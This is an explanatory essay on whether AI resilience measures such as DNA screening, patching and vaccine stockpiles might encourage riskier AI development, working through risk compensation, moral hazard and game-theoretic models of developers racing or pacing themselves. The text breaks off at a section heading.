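# Risk compensation and AI resilience: whether protecting society encourages riskier AI development

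## What AI resilience is and how behaviour could offset it

AI resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from artificial intelligence. Typical measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, patching the software that runs power grids, stockpiling vaccines and rehearsing the response to a cyberattack. These measures work mostly outside the AI models, unlike AI companies' efforts to make models refuse dangerous requests.

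Risk compensation means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in the 1970s, when he argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Similarly, if AI resilience makes society better able to withstand harm from AI, developers, governments and the public may tolerate faster or less careful AI development. The added danger may offset some or all of the protection, or even outweigh it.

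Much of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Such a company can race, developing AI at full speed, or pace itself, developing AI only as fast as safety advances. The worry is that resilience makes developers more likely to race.

### Two definitions of resilience

The broad definition above comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts worked on. The report groups resilience measures by what they do before, during and after a shock. For example, if someone planned a biological attack with the help of AI, DNA screening would help society resist by making the attack less likely. Contact tracing and early-detection networks would help absorb the harm, stocks of vaccines and antibiotics would speed recovery, and stronger international biosecurity rules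 would help society adapt to the next threat. Many measures serve more than one of these purposes.

Hardening is a narrower term than resilience and covers concrete protective measures outside the AI model, such as patched infrastructure or stockpiled vaccines. A media-literacy course or a liability law may add to resilience without hardening anything.

How well resilience measures work against AI is largely unknown. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of effectiveness in an AI context, and they drew their examples from non-AI precedents. This makes risk compensation hard to study, because estimating what share of a protective effect people have undone requires knowing how large the effect was to begin with.

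Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use "resilience" differently. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while "holding fixed" which capabilities exist and how they spread, and resilience as society's capacity to adapt. For example, stockpiling a vaccine would be adaptation, and resilience would be the ability to recognise the need for the stockpile, buy it and check that it works.

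Their framework divides the path to harm into five steps. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on AI models act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the rest. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing messages (emails tailored to trick a particular person into giving away access) to target an arms manufacturer. To *avoid* the dangerous use, the company can make staff names and contact details hard to find, and the state can threaten credible punishment. To *defend* against the emails that still arrive, the company can train staff to spot them and let only a few people open the most sensitive files. To *remedy* the damage if the criminal gets in anyway, the company can, for instance, keep false documents on its servers,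 which would make the stolen files less useful to a hostile government that buys them.

Society chooses among such measures in a repeating cycle of three steps. It identifies and assesses the risks, finds and compares possible responses, then puts the chosen ones in place and measures whether they work. In the phishing case, a government might learn from tests before a model's release that it writes convincing lures in bulk. Officials would then compare the cost of staff training with that of tighter access rules, introduce one of them, and count the break-ins. These steps require state capacity, meaning a government's staff, expertise, information and legal powers to carry out policy. Officials need much the same capacity to regulate AI developers, which is the basis for the opposite claim that resilience work might lead to more control over AI development.

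The definition holds the spread of AI capabilities fixed, which is a sensible way to isolate what a measure does but leaves out risk compensation. Bernardi and colleagues also argue that adaptation can enable open development, in which companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. If companies do so because society has adapted, the spread of capabilities is no longer fixed. Bernardi and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may well be one, since open models help innovation and outside scrutiny. But it is also a behavioural response to protection, which an assessment based only on the definition will miss.

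### Who pays for resilience

The benefits of resilience are spread widely, so each company or agency has a reason to leave the spending to others. Governments, industry and philanthropists still fund some of it. Bengio and colleagues mention a project of the US defence research agency DARPA to translate old, insecure code into a safer programming language, a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, and seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute that total up to £4 million. For comparison, they put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024.

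The largest promise by far comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, and owns about a quarter of it. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the Foundation pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience together in October 2025. The Foundation did not specify how the money would be split between the two. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes.

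The known figure for resilience alone is much smaller. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience programme, had reported by June that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas, which are biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Bernardi and colleagues would mostly class work on model safety as changing the technology rather than adapting to it, so even $130 million is an overestimate of spending on resilience in their sense. The sum would be larger under a looser definition that included the economic effects of AI, which Zaremba regards as part of the wider resilience agenda. The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик* describes the Foundation's separate $250 million programme for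 those effects.

By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments across all its programmes over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). If the June figure for resilience still holds, it is about an eighth of the total. The Foundation's giving has grown steeply. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, reports a tax filing that shows it gave about $41 million in the whole of 2025. The filing also values the Foundation's holdings at $167 billion at the end of that year, practically all of it OpenAI equity or rights to shares. The biggest prospective funder of protection against AI therefore grows richer as one frontier developer does, so protection and development are not independent of each other, though this is not evidence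 that the money makes anyone more tolerant of faster development.

### Risk compensation, moral hazard and crowding out

People often conflate several different ways protection can change behaviour. Suppose a developer has built a model that is good at finding software flaws and must decide when to release it.

In one scenario, hospitals and power companies have just patched their systems. An AI release now threatens less damage than it would have a year earlier, so the developer skips six months of further testing and releases at once. This is risk compensation, because the danger has fallen, or the developer believes it has, and the developer gives up some of that added safety to release sooner.

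Now suppose that the hospitals are as vulnerable as ever, but the government has promised to compensate the victims of AI-assisted attacks. An early release would do just as much damage, but the developer would expect to pay for less of it. This is moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. The government's promise is a backstop, an expectation that the public will cover losses a private actor cannot. "Remedy" measures, such as the compensation schemes for cyberattacks that Bernardi and colleagues suggest, seem more prone to moral hazard than patches are. Insurance could encourage either caution or risk-taking. Bengio and colleagues list it as a way to encourage investment in safety, which is plausible if careless developers pay higher premiums and much less so if everyone pays the same.

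Crowding out means doing less safety work because others do more. For example, a foundation might pay an independent institute to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the developer might respond by shrinking its own testing team. Total testing then increases by less than the foundation paid for. This can happen without any change to the release date or any offer to cover losses.

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one effect may not work on another. Making the developer liable for damage would counter moral hazard but do little about risk compensation, because a fully liable developer still has reason to take less care when the expected damage falls. A funder could counter crowding out by requiring developers to maintain their own spending as a condition of help.

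### Calculating the offset

The offset is the share of a measure's protective effect that changed behaviour takes away. Suppose that a patching programme should cut the expected yearly losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks from 100 to 60, provided everyone carries on as before. (Expected losses are the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up.) Developers then release more capable models sooner, and the losses come out at 80. The programme should have saved 40 and in fact saved 20:

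offset = (80 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.5

If losses had stayed at 60, the offset would be 0. At 100 it would be 1, and the programme would have achieved nothing. At 110 it would be 1.25, and society would have been safer without the programme. If the programme had made people more careful and losses had fallen to 50, the offset would be −0.25. An offset of one half still leaves society better protected than before, so evidence that people responded to a measure does not show that the measure failed.

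The same arithmetic shows how much behaviour would have to change to offset a measure. If losses rise in proportion to the amount of risky development, that development must grow by a third to push losses from 60 to 80, and by two thirds to push them back to 100. Cancelling a weak measure that brings losses down to 90 would take only 11 per cent more risky development, while cancelling a strong one that brings them down to 10 would take a tenfold increase. Modest measures still seem the easiest to undo even though proportionality is a doubtful assumption for AI, where a new model may be dangerous in ways its predecessor was not.

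In practice, the 60 is the hard number to find, because nobody observes what would have happened if behaviour had not changed. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* presents road safety as a success of adaptation because road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and new norms on drink-driving all contributed to the fall. The total fall does not show how much safer the roads would have become if drivers had not reacted to these changes.

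The result also depends on which harms are included in the total. An AI system is misaligned if it tends to act against what people intend or value. Takeover is the extreme case, in which a misaligned system seizes control that humans cannot win back. Faster development may also bring forward rapid self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress speeds up sharply. Bengio and colleagues consider such an acceleration plausible before 2030. Patching hospital software offers little protection against takeover. If it nonetheless encourages faster development, counting only cyberattacks could make the offset look small even as the overall danger rises.

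A positive offset also does not prove that protection left society worse off, since the extra activity may be worth having. Zaremba's model for resilience is electricity. It caused such alarm in its early years that cities debated giving it up, but insulated wires, circuit breakers and safety codes then made it safer and more widely available. Few people would regret its spread. AI is harder to judge because of externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those who chose the action. A driver who speeds because of a seat belt gets home sooner and shares the harm of any crash. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers bear only some of the potential harm from the risks they create.

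### What the claim needs in order to hold

Resilience leads to riskier development only if somebody notices the protection. The people who set an AI developer's release dates may never learn about screening at a DNA-synthesis company, but they are likely to hear about a $25 billion pledge. They may also hear about it years before the money has built anything. If the developer becomes less careful at that point, it adds risk while there is still almost no protection.

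For added protection to encourage risk-taking, whoever notices it must also have been holding back for fear of harm. A developer waiting for computer chips or a working product will not change its plans because a power grid becomes more secure. A developer already moving as fast as it can has no caution to give up. This is probably the most important condition, and whether it holds is a factual question about particular companies at particular times.

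Finally, that person has to be able to speed up. A developer may need chips, money and staff to do so, or may only need to drop a round of tests. For a minister or legislator, who can hold back an entire industry, speeding up means lifting a restriction or not passing one.

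## How a single developer responds to protection

Even a developer with no competitors has a reason to give up some of its added safety for more capability. The economist Philip Trammell explains why in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He suggests this may already have happened when companies trained models on people's ratings of their answers. This training makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Trammell tries to work out when to expect a large or small effect, and does not claim to know how large it is in AI.

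### The choice between capability and survival

In Trammell's model, a developer deploys an AI system that either causes an existential catastrophe at once or proves safe. C is how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. S is how much safety work people outside the company do before the developer chooses C. The developer values the catastrophe at zero, life without AI at k, and life with a safe AI system at C + k. So k is how much worse the catastrophe is than never building the system.

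The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), where e is about 2.718. It is 1 when C is zero and falls as capability grows, but it falls more slowly if there has been more safety work. The developer wants the highest expected utility, which is the probability of survival times the value of surviving:

expected utility = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the best level of capability, differentiate with respect to C and set the result to zero:

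e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0, so C = S − k

If S is no greater than k, the developer deploys nothing. Above that point, each extra unit of safety work leads to one extra unit of capability. Putting C = S − k back into the survival formula gives:

probability of survival = e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(k/S − 1)

When k is positive, more safety work (a higher S) makes catastrophe more likely. Take k = 1. With S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the risk of catastrophe is 39 per cent. If outsiders doubled the safety work to S = 4 and C stayed at 1, the risk would fall to 22 per cent. But the developer responds by moving to C = 3, and the risk rises to 53 per cent, an offset of about 1.8 times the expected reduction.

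This happens because the developer keeps adding capability until a little more would lower its chance of survival by the same proportion as it raised the value of surviving. Doubling safety, S, halves the proportional loss in survival from each addition to capability. The value of surviving, C + k, must then double from 2 to 4 before the loss and the gain balance again. Since k is still 1, capability, C, has to rise from 1 to 3, so it triples while safety only doubles.

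If the developer thought life without AI was as bad as the catastrophe, k would be zero and the chance of survival would be 37 per cent however much safety work anyone did. The offset would be exactly 1. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer would prefer the catastrophe to having no AI. Trammell considers a positive k more typical.

He compares safety work to better carrot-farming technology. When carrots become cheaper, a shopper who also buys potatoes will probably buy more carrots, and may buy fewer potatoes if the two are close substitutes. In this analogy, carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. Safety work acts like a drop in the price of carrots because it allows more capability at the same chance of survival.

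How badly the safety work backfires depends on the survival formula. A commenter objected that some uses of AI surely pose no existential threat, whereas in the model the danger starts with the first unit of capability. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still perfectly safe. He also tried a formula in which danger builds slowly at first, 1 − C²/S, and found that with k = 0 survival stays at two thirds whatever S is. With k = 1, survival under this formula falls from 85 to 81 per cent when S doubles from 2 to 4, so the safety work still does harm, but much less than under the original formula.

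The order of events also matters. If the developer chose C before outsiders did their safety work, that work could only help. In practice, developers and outsiders keep adjusting to each other after a delay, so the actual outcome lies between this case and the one where the developer chooses second. The model also omits crowding out, because its developer does no safety work to cut.

### The ceiling on useful capability

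The most doubtful assumption is that the developer can always gain from more capability. Capability costs money, and beyond some point a company would not want more even if there were no danger. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling. The developer still chooses C = S − k until C reaches the ceiling, and C then stays there.

Suppose the ceiling is 3 and k is 1. As safety work (S) increases, survival falls from 100 per cent at S = 1, where the developer deploys nothing, to 47 per cent at S = 4, where the developer reaches the ceiling. Beyond that point, more safety work brings its full benefit, and survival rises to 61 per cent at S = 6 and 69 per cent at S = 8.

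Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because reckless flying would offer passengers little more than a slightly faster trip and a slightly cheaper ticket. Heroin use, by contrast, is far below its ceiling. Far fewer people use heroin than drink alcohol, presumably because heroin is so dangerous. If it became exactly as safe as alcohol, he expects it would eventually be more popular than alcohol and kill more people than alcohol does now.

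He finds it implausible that the response would stop abruptly at the ceiling. If planes became 1 per cent safer, pilots would probably become very slightly more careless. But the offset should shrink closer to the ceiling, which is one reason he expects it usually to be partial. The other reason is that developers take time to catch up after the safety work takes effect, and risk is lower in the meantime.

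### When the catastrophe becomes milder

Resilience measures can enter the model in two ways. Screening DNA orders makes an attack less likely to succeed, so it works like an increase in S. A stock of vaccines makes an attack less damaging. Trammell does not consider this second kind of protection, but extending his model to cover it requires only a smaller k, because a milder catastrophe is closer in value to life without AI.

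According to the survival formula, e^(k/S − 1), lowering k while S stays fixed lowers the chance of avoiding the catastrophe, because the developer has less to fear. Society is better off only if the smaller damage more than makes up for the higher probability of catastrophe. The table shows the result for S = 4. The expected loss is the probability of failure times k, the damage measured against a world without the AI system.

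| Damage if the system fails (k) | Capability chosen (C) | Probability of failure | Expected loss | Expected loss if C had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 22% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2 | 39% | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 3 | 53% | 0.53 | 0.22 |

Cutting the damage by a third raises society's expected loss from 0.66 to 0.79, an offset of about 1.6. Cutting it by two thirds lowers the expected loss to 0.53, an offset of about 0.7. With these numbers, resilience has to remove more than half of the damage to reduce the expected loss at all. Partial resilience can therefore increase the expected loss, even when everyone judges the danger correctly.

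The figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real values of S and k or the shape of the survival curve. The extension applies only to disasters that preparation can make less severe, such as an epidemic or a cyberattack, so it does not cover extinction. It also assumes that the developer cares about the reduction in damage. If the developer ignores what a pandemic would do to other people, vaccines for them will not change its plans.

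### Lowering the loss or lowering its probability

Economists have long distinguished the two kinds of protection. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) called spending that makes a loss less likely "self-protection" and spending that makes it smaller "self-insurance". *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024), a survey of the research since then, includes burglar alarms and vaccinations among its examples of self-protection. A vaccine stockpile would count as self-insurance, which need not involve an insurance company.

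Protection against damage can displace efforts to prevent it. Suppose a company faces a 10 per cent chance each year of a cyberattack that would cost it $100 million. Security testing at $4 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $5 million in expected damage, so the company pays for it. The company then installs backups that halve the damage from any attack. Testing now prevents only $2.5 million in expected damage, less than it costs, so the company stops testing. Expected damage is then $5 million a year, the same as before the backups.

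Protection does not automatically encourage a developer to take more risk. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, summarises Ehrlich and Becker's results as showing that insurance bought from a company is a substitute for self-insurance but can be a complement to self-protection. An insurer that charges careful customers less gives them an extra reason to be careful, whereas vaccine stockpiles and backups come with no such discount.

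Governments can make the same mistake as the company, and they have less excuse. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) describes a hypothetical island that floods every other year without dikes and every eleven years with 15-foot dikes. The islanders can also set food aside in dry years. Higher dikes make this much easier, because the islanders can save one flood year's food over ten dry years instead of one.

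Suppose one agency builds the dikes and another runs the food stores, and the stores fully make up for whatever a flood destroys. People are then as well off in flood years as in dry ones, so the only remaining benefit of dikes is that they make the stores cheaper. If the dike builders overlook that saving, they build nothing. Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard because the island bears the costs itself. They recommend planning dikes and stores together. An AI regulator and a health ministry that plan separately could make the same error if the regulator treats full vaccine stores as a reason to stop preventing outbreaks.

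### Who is worse off

The company with the backups has the same expected damage as before, but it saves $4 million a year on testing. It gains overall if the backups cost less than that.

Better protection benefits any actor that bears all the harm from its choice and judges that harm correctly. The actor can carry on as before and be better off, so it takes more risk only if that is better still. In Trammell's example, the developer's expected utility is 1.21 before outsiders double the safety work. Afterwards, it is 1.56 if the developer leaves C unchanged and 1.89 if it moves to C = 3. The developer chooses C = 3 and accepts a lower chance of survival because it values what it gets in return.

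Protection therefore harms society only if the developer ignores harm to others or is mistaken about the danger. Suppose society gets the same benefits from AI as the developer but would lose more in a catastrophe. When S rises from 2 to 4, the expected benefit of a safe system rises from 0.61 to 1.42, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 13 percentage points. Society is worse off if its loss from a catastrophe would be more than about six times the developer's. People who get none of the benefits are worse off if their expected loss rises at all. In the resilience example, people who bear a fixed share of the damage lose 19 per cent more on average when k falls from 3 to 2.

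A developer that suffers no harm from a catastrophe, and keeps its gains even if one occurs, chooses the ceiling value of C whatever anyone does about safety. If the ceiling is 3, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 22 to 47 per cent, and the offset is zero. The offset is therefore not largest for the least responsible developers. Such a developer is more dangerous than the careful one at S = 2, but equally dangerous at S = 4, where both choose C = 3. Protection is most likely to make society worse off when a developer bears enough of the harm to hold back, but much less than society does.

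### Mistakes about how much protection there is

So far the developer has known exactly how dangerous its system is. Suppose it hears of a large resilience programme and behaves as if S had risen from 2 to 4, when nothing has changed yet. With k = 1 it moves to C = 3, and survival falls from 61 to 22 per cent. The developer's own expected utility also drops to 0.89, less than the 1 it would get from deploying nothing. The extra risk brings no compensating benefit, unlike the extra risk a fully informed developer chooses to take.

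If a developer always believes that there has been twice as much safety work as there has, it takes too much risk at every level of S. But Trammell shows that this constant overconfidence does not change whether an increase in S helps or hurts. Misjudging the effect of *additional* work matters more. The offset grows if the developer overestimates how much each improvement achieves, and shrinks if the developer underestimates it.

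One commenter doubted that AI developers and their critics want different things, since many safety researchers also hope for great benefits from AI, and argued that the two groups mostly disagree about how large the danger is. Trammell thought that their preferences do differ but accepted that beliefs might matter more. In his view, the logic of risk compensation holds either way, provided that the groups disagree by a constant proportion.

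Another commenter concluded from this that when people greatly overestimate how much a measure has reduced risk, correcting them is worth the effort. Trammell agreed. For resilience, this would mean publishing what a programme has built and tested alongside the amount pledged.

### Whether developers have any restraint to relax

The most important objection in the comments was that developers hold back little for the sake of safety. If so, nothing offsets the benefit of safety work, which is "purely good in the straightforward way". The commenter thought this could plausibly remain true until either success or disaster.

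In the model, this means the developer is at the ceiling. The objection is correct but limited, and Trammell largely accepted it for the AI of 2024. He replied that the ceiling may move. Future systems might bring enormous benefits if they worked and enormous risks if they did not. A developer would then have good reason to stop well short of the capability it would choose in a risk-free world, and protection could lead it to go further.

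With the earlier numbers (a ceiling of 3 and k = 1), increasing S from 4 to 8 raises survival from 47 to 69 per cent. If a technical advance then lifts the ceiling to 10, the developer at S = 8 moves up to C = 7 and survival falls to 42 per cent. At S = 4 it would have stayed at C = 3, with survival at 47 per cent, so the protection that helped under the old ceiling now does harm. A developer's lack of restraint today is therefore only weak evidence that resilience built today will never lead to more risk-taking.

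The commenter also argued that if every developer were holding back, the main danger would come from one that underestimated the risk and pressed ahead. Much safety research helps people reach a shared view of how large the risks are, which could prevent this. Trammell welcomed the point, and said that worry about risk compensation could then be a reason to keep safety research focused on building that shared view. The argument gives less support to resilience programmes, because people learn little about how dangerous the next model is from patching a power grid. They would learn more from a programme that also tested how well new models could attack the grid.

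Which of the two is right about AI now depends on how much frontier developers are holding back and why, which cannot be determined from the model.

### Choosing protection that is hard to offset

Trammell advises people who want to make catastrophe less likely to look for work that developers cannot quickly turn into more capability. They can choose measures with a long delay between the protection and any response. They can also improve the safety of systems that developers will deploy anyway, without making it much safer to deploy the ones they are holding back.

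A developer with k = 1 might have to choose between a moderate system worth C = 1 and a powerful one worth C = 3. The moderate system has an 80 per cent chance of proving safe and the powerful one 35 per cent, so their expected utilities are 1.6 and 1.4, and the developer picks the moderate system. A measure that raises the moderate system's chance by ten points leaves the choice unchanged, and survival rises from 80 to 90 per cent. A measure that raises the powerful system's chance by the same ten points, to 45 per cent, lifts its expected utility to 1.8, so the developer switches and survival falls from 80 to 45 per cent.

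For resilience, this favours defences against models already in use. Fixing software flaws that today's models can find protects people from an existing danger and does little to make a much stronger model safe to release. But Trammell cautions that there can be other reasons to work on the most capable systems. For example, companies may already be doing plenty of work on systems close to release, so outside help there is more likely to crowd out their own.

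He also prefers measures that work better than people think. The extreme case would be improving safety in secret, but he doubts this is practical because a developer has to know about a new safety technique to use it. Resilience measures avoid this problem, since a hospital can patch its computers without telling any AI company. But secrecy would make it hard for the public to check that the work had been done and for the people running it to raise money.

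The surest remedy is to combine protection with a limit on capability. In the first example, a rule holding the developer at C = 1 would have let survival rise from 61 to 78 per cent when S doubled, with no offset. Trammell also suggests tests to show developers who underestimate the danger of their models how dangerous they are. He warns that such approaches may backfire for other reasons. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a later forum post, describes one way this could happen. When research shows that more safeguards are needed, cautious companies slow down to adopt them, and reckless companies that ignore them pull ahead.

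## How rivalry between developers changes the response

Competition gives a developer another reason to respond to better protection of society by developing AI faster, because a rival may do so if it does not. It can also lead developers to slow down when none would do so alone, if each acts on the understanding that the others will slow down too.

### Why a safety breakthrough can leave the risk unchanged

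Robert Trager and four co-authors set out the safety-performance tradeoff model in a 2022 working paper. The group Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive web app. The group introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet the systems in use a few years later are as risky as before.

Suppose two rival companies can each build a system that scores 50 for performance and has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, or one that scores 70 and has an 80 per cent chance. Both build the weaker system, because neither will accept a 20 per cent chance of disaster. The breakthrough then raises the chance of being safe to 95 per cent for the weaker system and 90 per cent for the stronger one. Keeping the weaker system would now be safer, but a company that did so would lose customers if its rival built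 the stronger one. The stronger system now carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which both companies have accepted before. Both therefore build it, the risk returns to 10 per cent, and the offset is 1.

Now suppose that raising performance beyond 70 is prohibitively expensive. If another breakthrough raises the safety of that system from 90 to 95 per cent, the companies cannot trade the gain for performance, so the risk halves. This limit works like the ceiling in Trammell's model of a single developer, so safety improvements are again most useful once companies have reached it.

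In Trammell's basic model, safety work makes things worse whenever the developer prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. In the tradeoff model, it does so only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Both results depend on assumed formulas, and neither model has been fitted to the behaviour of real companies.

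Resilience fits the puzzle fairly well. A patched power grid protects against every company's models, so it gives no company an advantage over the others. But it changes the companies' choices only if fear of an attack on the grid helped keep them at 50.

### The dangerous valley

Protection can make a release safe enough to be worthwhile for the developer but not for everyone else. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this range of safety levels a "dangerous valley".

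For example, suppose that releasing a system would benefit the developer by 10 and society by 10. A catastrophe would cause a loss of 20 to the developer and 200 to society. The developer releases the system if the probability of catastrophe is below 50 per cent, but society benefits only if it is below 5 per cent. Alignment work that cuts the probability from 60 to 30 per cent therefore leads the developer to release the system, with an expected loss to society of 50. If the work had cut the probability to 3 per cent, society would have had an expected gain of 4.

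Rivalry widens the valley. If the developer would also lose 5 in business to a competitor by holding back, it releases the system at any probability below 75 per cent.

Guest and colleagues wrote about alignment, but resilience can lead into the same valley by reducing the damage from a catastrophe. Suppose the probability of catastrophe stays at 60 per cent and better preparation cuts both losses by a quarter, to 15 for the developer and 150 for society. With no competitor, the developer now expects to gain 1 from a release and goes ahead, while society expects to lose 80. Without the preparation, the developer would not have released, and there would have been no loss.

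Like developers, regulators and the public can accept a release because a system has become somewhat safer, and the same applies to decisions about starting or continuing training. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block releases, and limits on who can obtain the largest computing clusters. They also want developers to guard model weights against theft, since a thief could release a system that its developer was holding back. They are confident that such measures can keep alignment work beneficial overall, and they recommend strengthening society's defences against people who misuse AI.

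### Cheaper computing power for competing developers

Public support for developers can backfire in a similar way. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Higher performance improves a developer's chance of winning a prize, and a disaster harms all the developers.

Cheaper computing lets developers buy more performance and more safety, and the net effect on risk depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. In one example, performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing spent on them. Cheaper computing then makes disaster more likely if each 1 per cent gain in performance, on its own, cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by more than 1 per cent. If the cut is 1.5 per cent, doubling the computing spent on each lowers a developer's odds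 of avoiding disaster from 9 to 1 to about 7.6 to 1.

Subsidising only one developer can help if the subsidy is very large, because rivals can then no longer compete and the winner can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may just intensify the race. Even subsidising a somewhat more safety-conscious developer often makes disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, so the patterns have not been proved to hold in general.

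If a resilience fund gave developers computing power for defensive research, they might move their own computing power to capability work. This crowding out could also intensify the race.

### When rivals can hold back together

The models so far assume that each developer chooses only once. In fact, developers watch each other and can change speed, which makes mutual restraint possible. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two profit-maximising firms would pace themselves without government intervention.

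Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, slower than full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a hazard, a probability per year of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

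Suppose that the firms start level at the threshold and that the hazard above it is constant. They can race together or pace themselves together, keeping exactly to the threshold. The value of each path, as a multiple of current yearly profit, is:

joint pacing = 1 / (r − g × m)

joint racing = 1 / (r − m + λ)

Here r is the discount rate, m is the growth rate of profits when both firms race, and λ is the hazard. Suppose r = 0.05, m = 0.04 and g = 0.5. Pacing is then worth 33 years of current profit. With a hazard of 0.03, racing is worth 25 years, so both firms prefer pacing. If protection cuts the hazard to 0.01, racing is worth 50 years and pacing is still worth 33, so both prefer racing. Racing and pacing are worth the same when the hazard is (1 − g) × m = 0.02.

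Below this cutoff, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Above it, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour, though racing may be an equilibrium too.

Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher cutoff, because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. In both cases it gives up some growth from its own progress, but when its rival also slows down, it suffers less harm from the rival's progress. The higher cutoff is (1 − g) × α, where α is the growth in profits that a firm gets from its own progress. The joint growth of 0.04 does not determine α. It could come from a firm's own progress adding 0.08 and its rival's taking away 0.04, in which case the cutoff is 0.04.

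| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 33 | Racing |
| 0.03 | 25 | 33 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.05 | 17 | 33 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.03, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too.

The effect of protection therefore depends on what the firms were doing beforehand. If they were racing at a hazard of 0.03, cutting it to 0.01 lowers the probability of disaster over ten years from 26 to 10 per cent, and no change in their behaviour offsets this. If they were pacing, the same protection starts a race and raises the probability from zero to 10 per cent. The firms still gain, because the extra profit outweighs the risk to them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. If firms also cared about losses to others,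 they would find it easier to pace themselves.

### The two opposite effects of resilience

Resilience lowers the hazard, and it may also raise the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh suggest could stand for "institutional preparedness". A threshold that rises faster favours pacing.

Suppose protection has cut the hazard to 0.01, making racing worth more than pacing. Institutions then improve until the threshold rises at a speed of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Pacing is now worth 56, against 50 for racing, so it can last again. The firms have less reason to race because pacing now slows them by only a fifth of their full speed instead of half. Racing also remains an equilibrium because the hazard is below its cutoff, which is now 0.016.

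With a constant hazard, the balance depends on the hazard divided by 1 − g, the gap between full speed and the speed of the threshold. If protection halves both the hazard and this gap, the equilibria stay the same. A resilience programme is therefore less likely to start a race if it helps society keep up with new models as well as reducing the damage from them. For instance, a standing team that tests each new model and fixes the weaknesses it finds would raise the threshold continually. A single round of patches might raise it once, but the firms could then race up to the new threshold and face the same choice again.

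A one-off improvement in resilience can still matter if AI has moved far beyond what society is ready for. In the example with a hazard of 0.03, two equally advanced firms will not wait for the threshold to catch up if they are more than about 3.2 years of full-speed progress above it. Waiting would take over six years, during which their profits would not grow and the danger would continue. Raising the threshold to within that distance of the firms could make a joint pause worthwhile.

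Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Suppose each firm sees the other's progress only when the other releases a model. At a hazard of 0.03, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 20 years between development and release. If protection lowers the hazard to 0.021, pacing can survive a delay of less than two years. Protection can therefore make restraint fragile even when the hazard stays above the cutoff. The year counts come from invented inputs, but it is a general feature of the example that a lower hazard shortens the delay pacing can survive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could shorten the delay between development and detection by tracking unreleased models.

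### How much of racing comes from the contest

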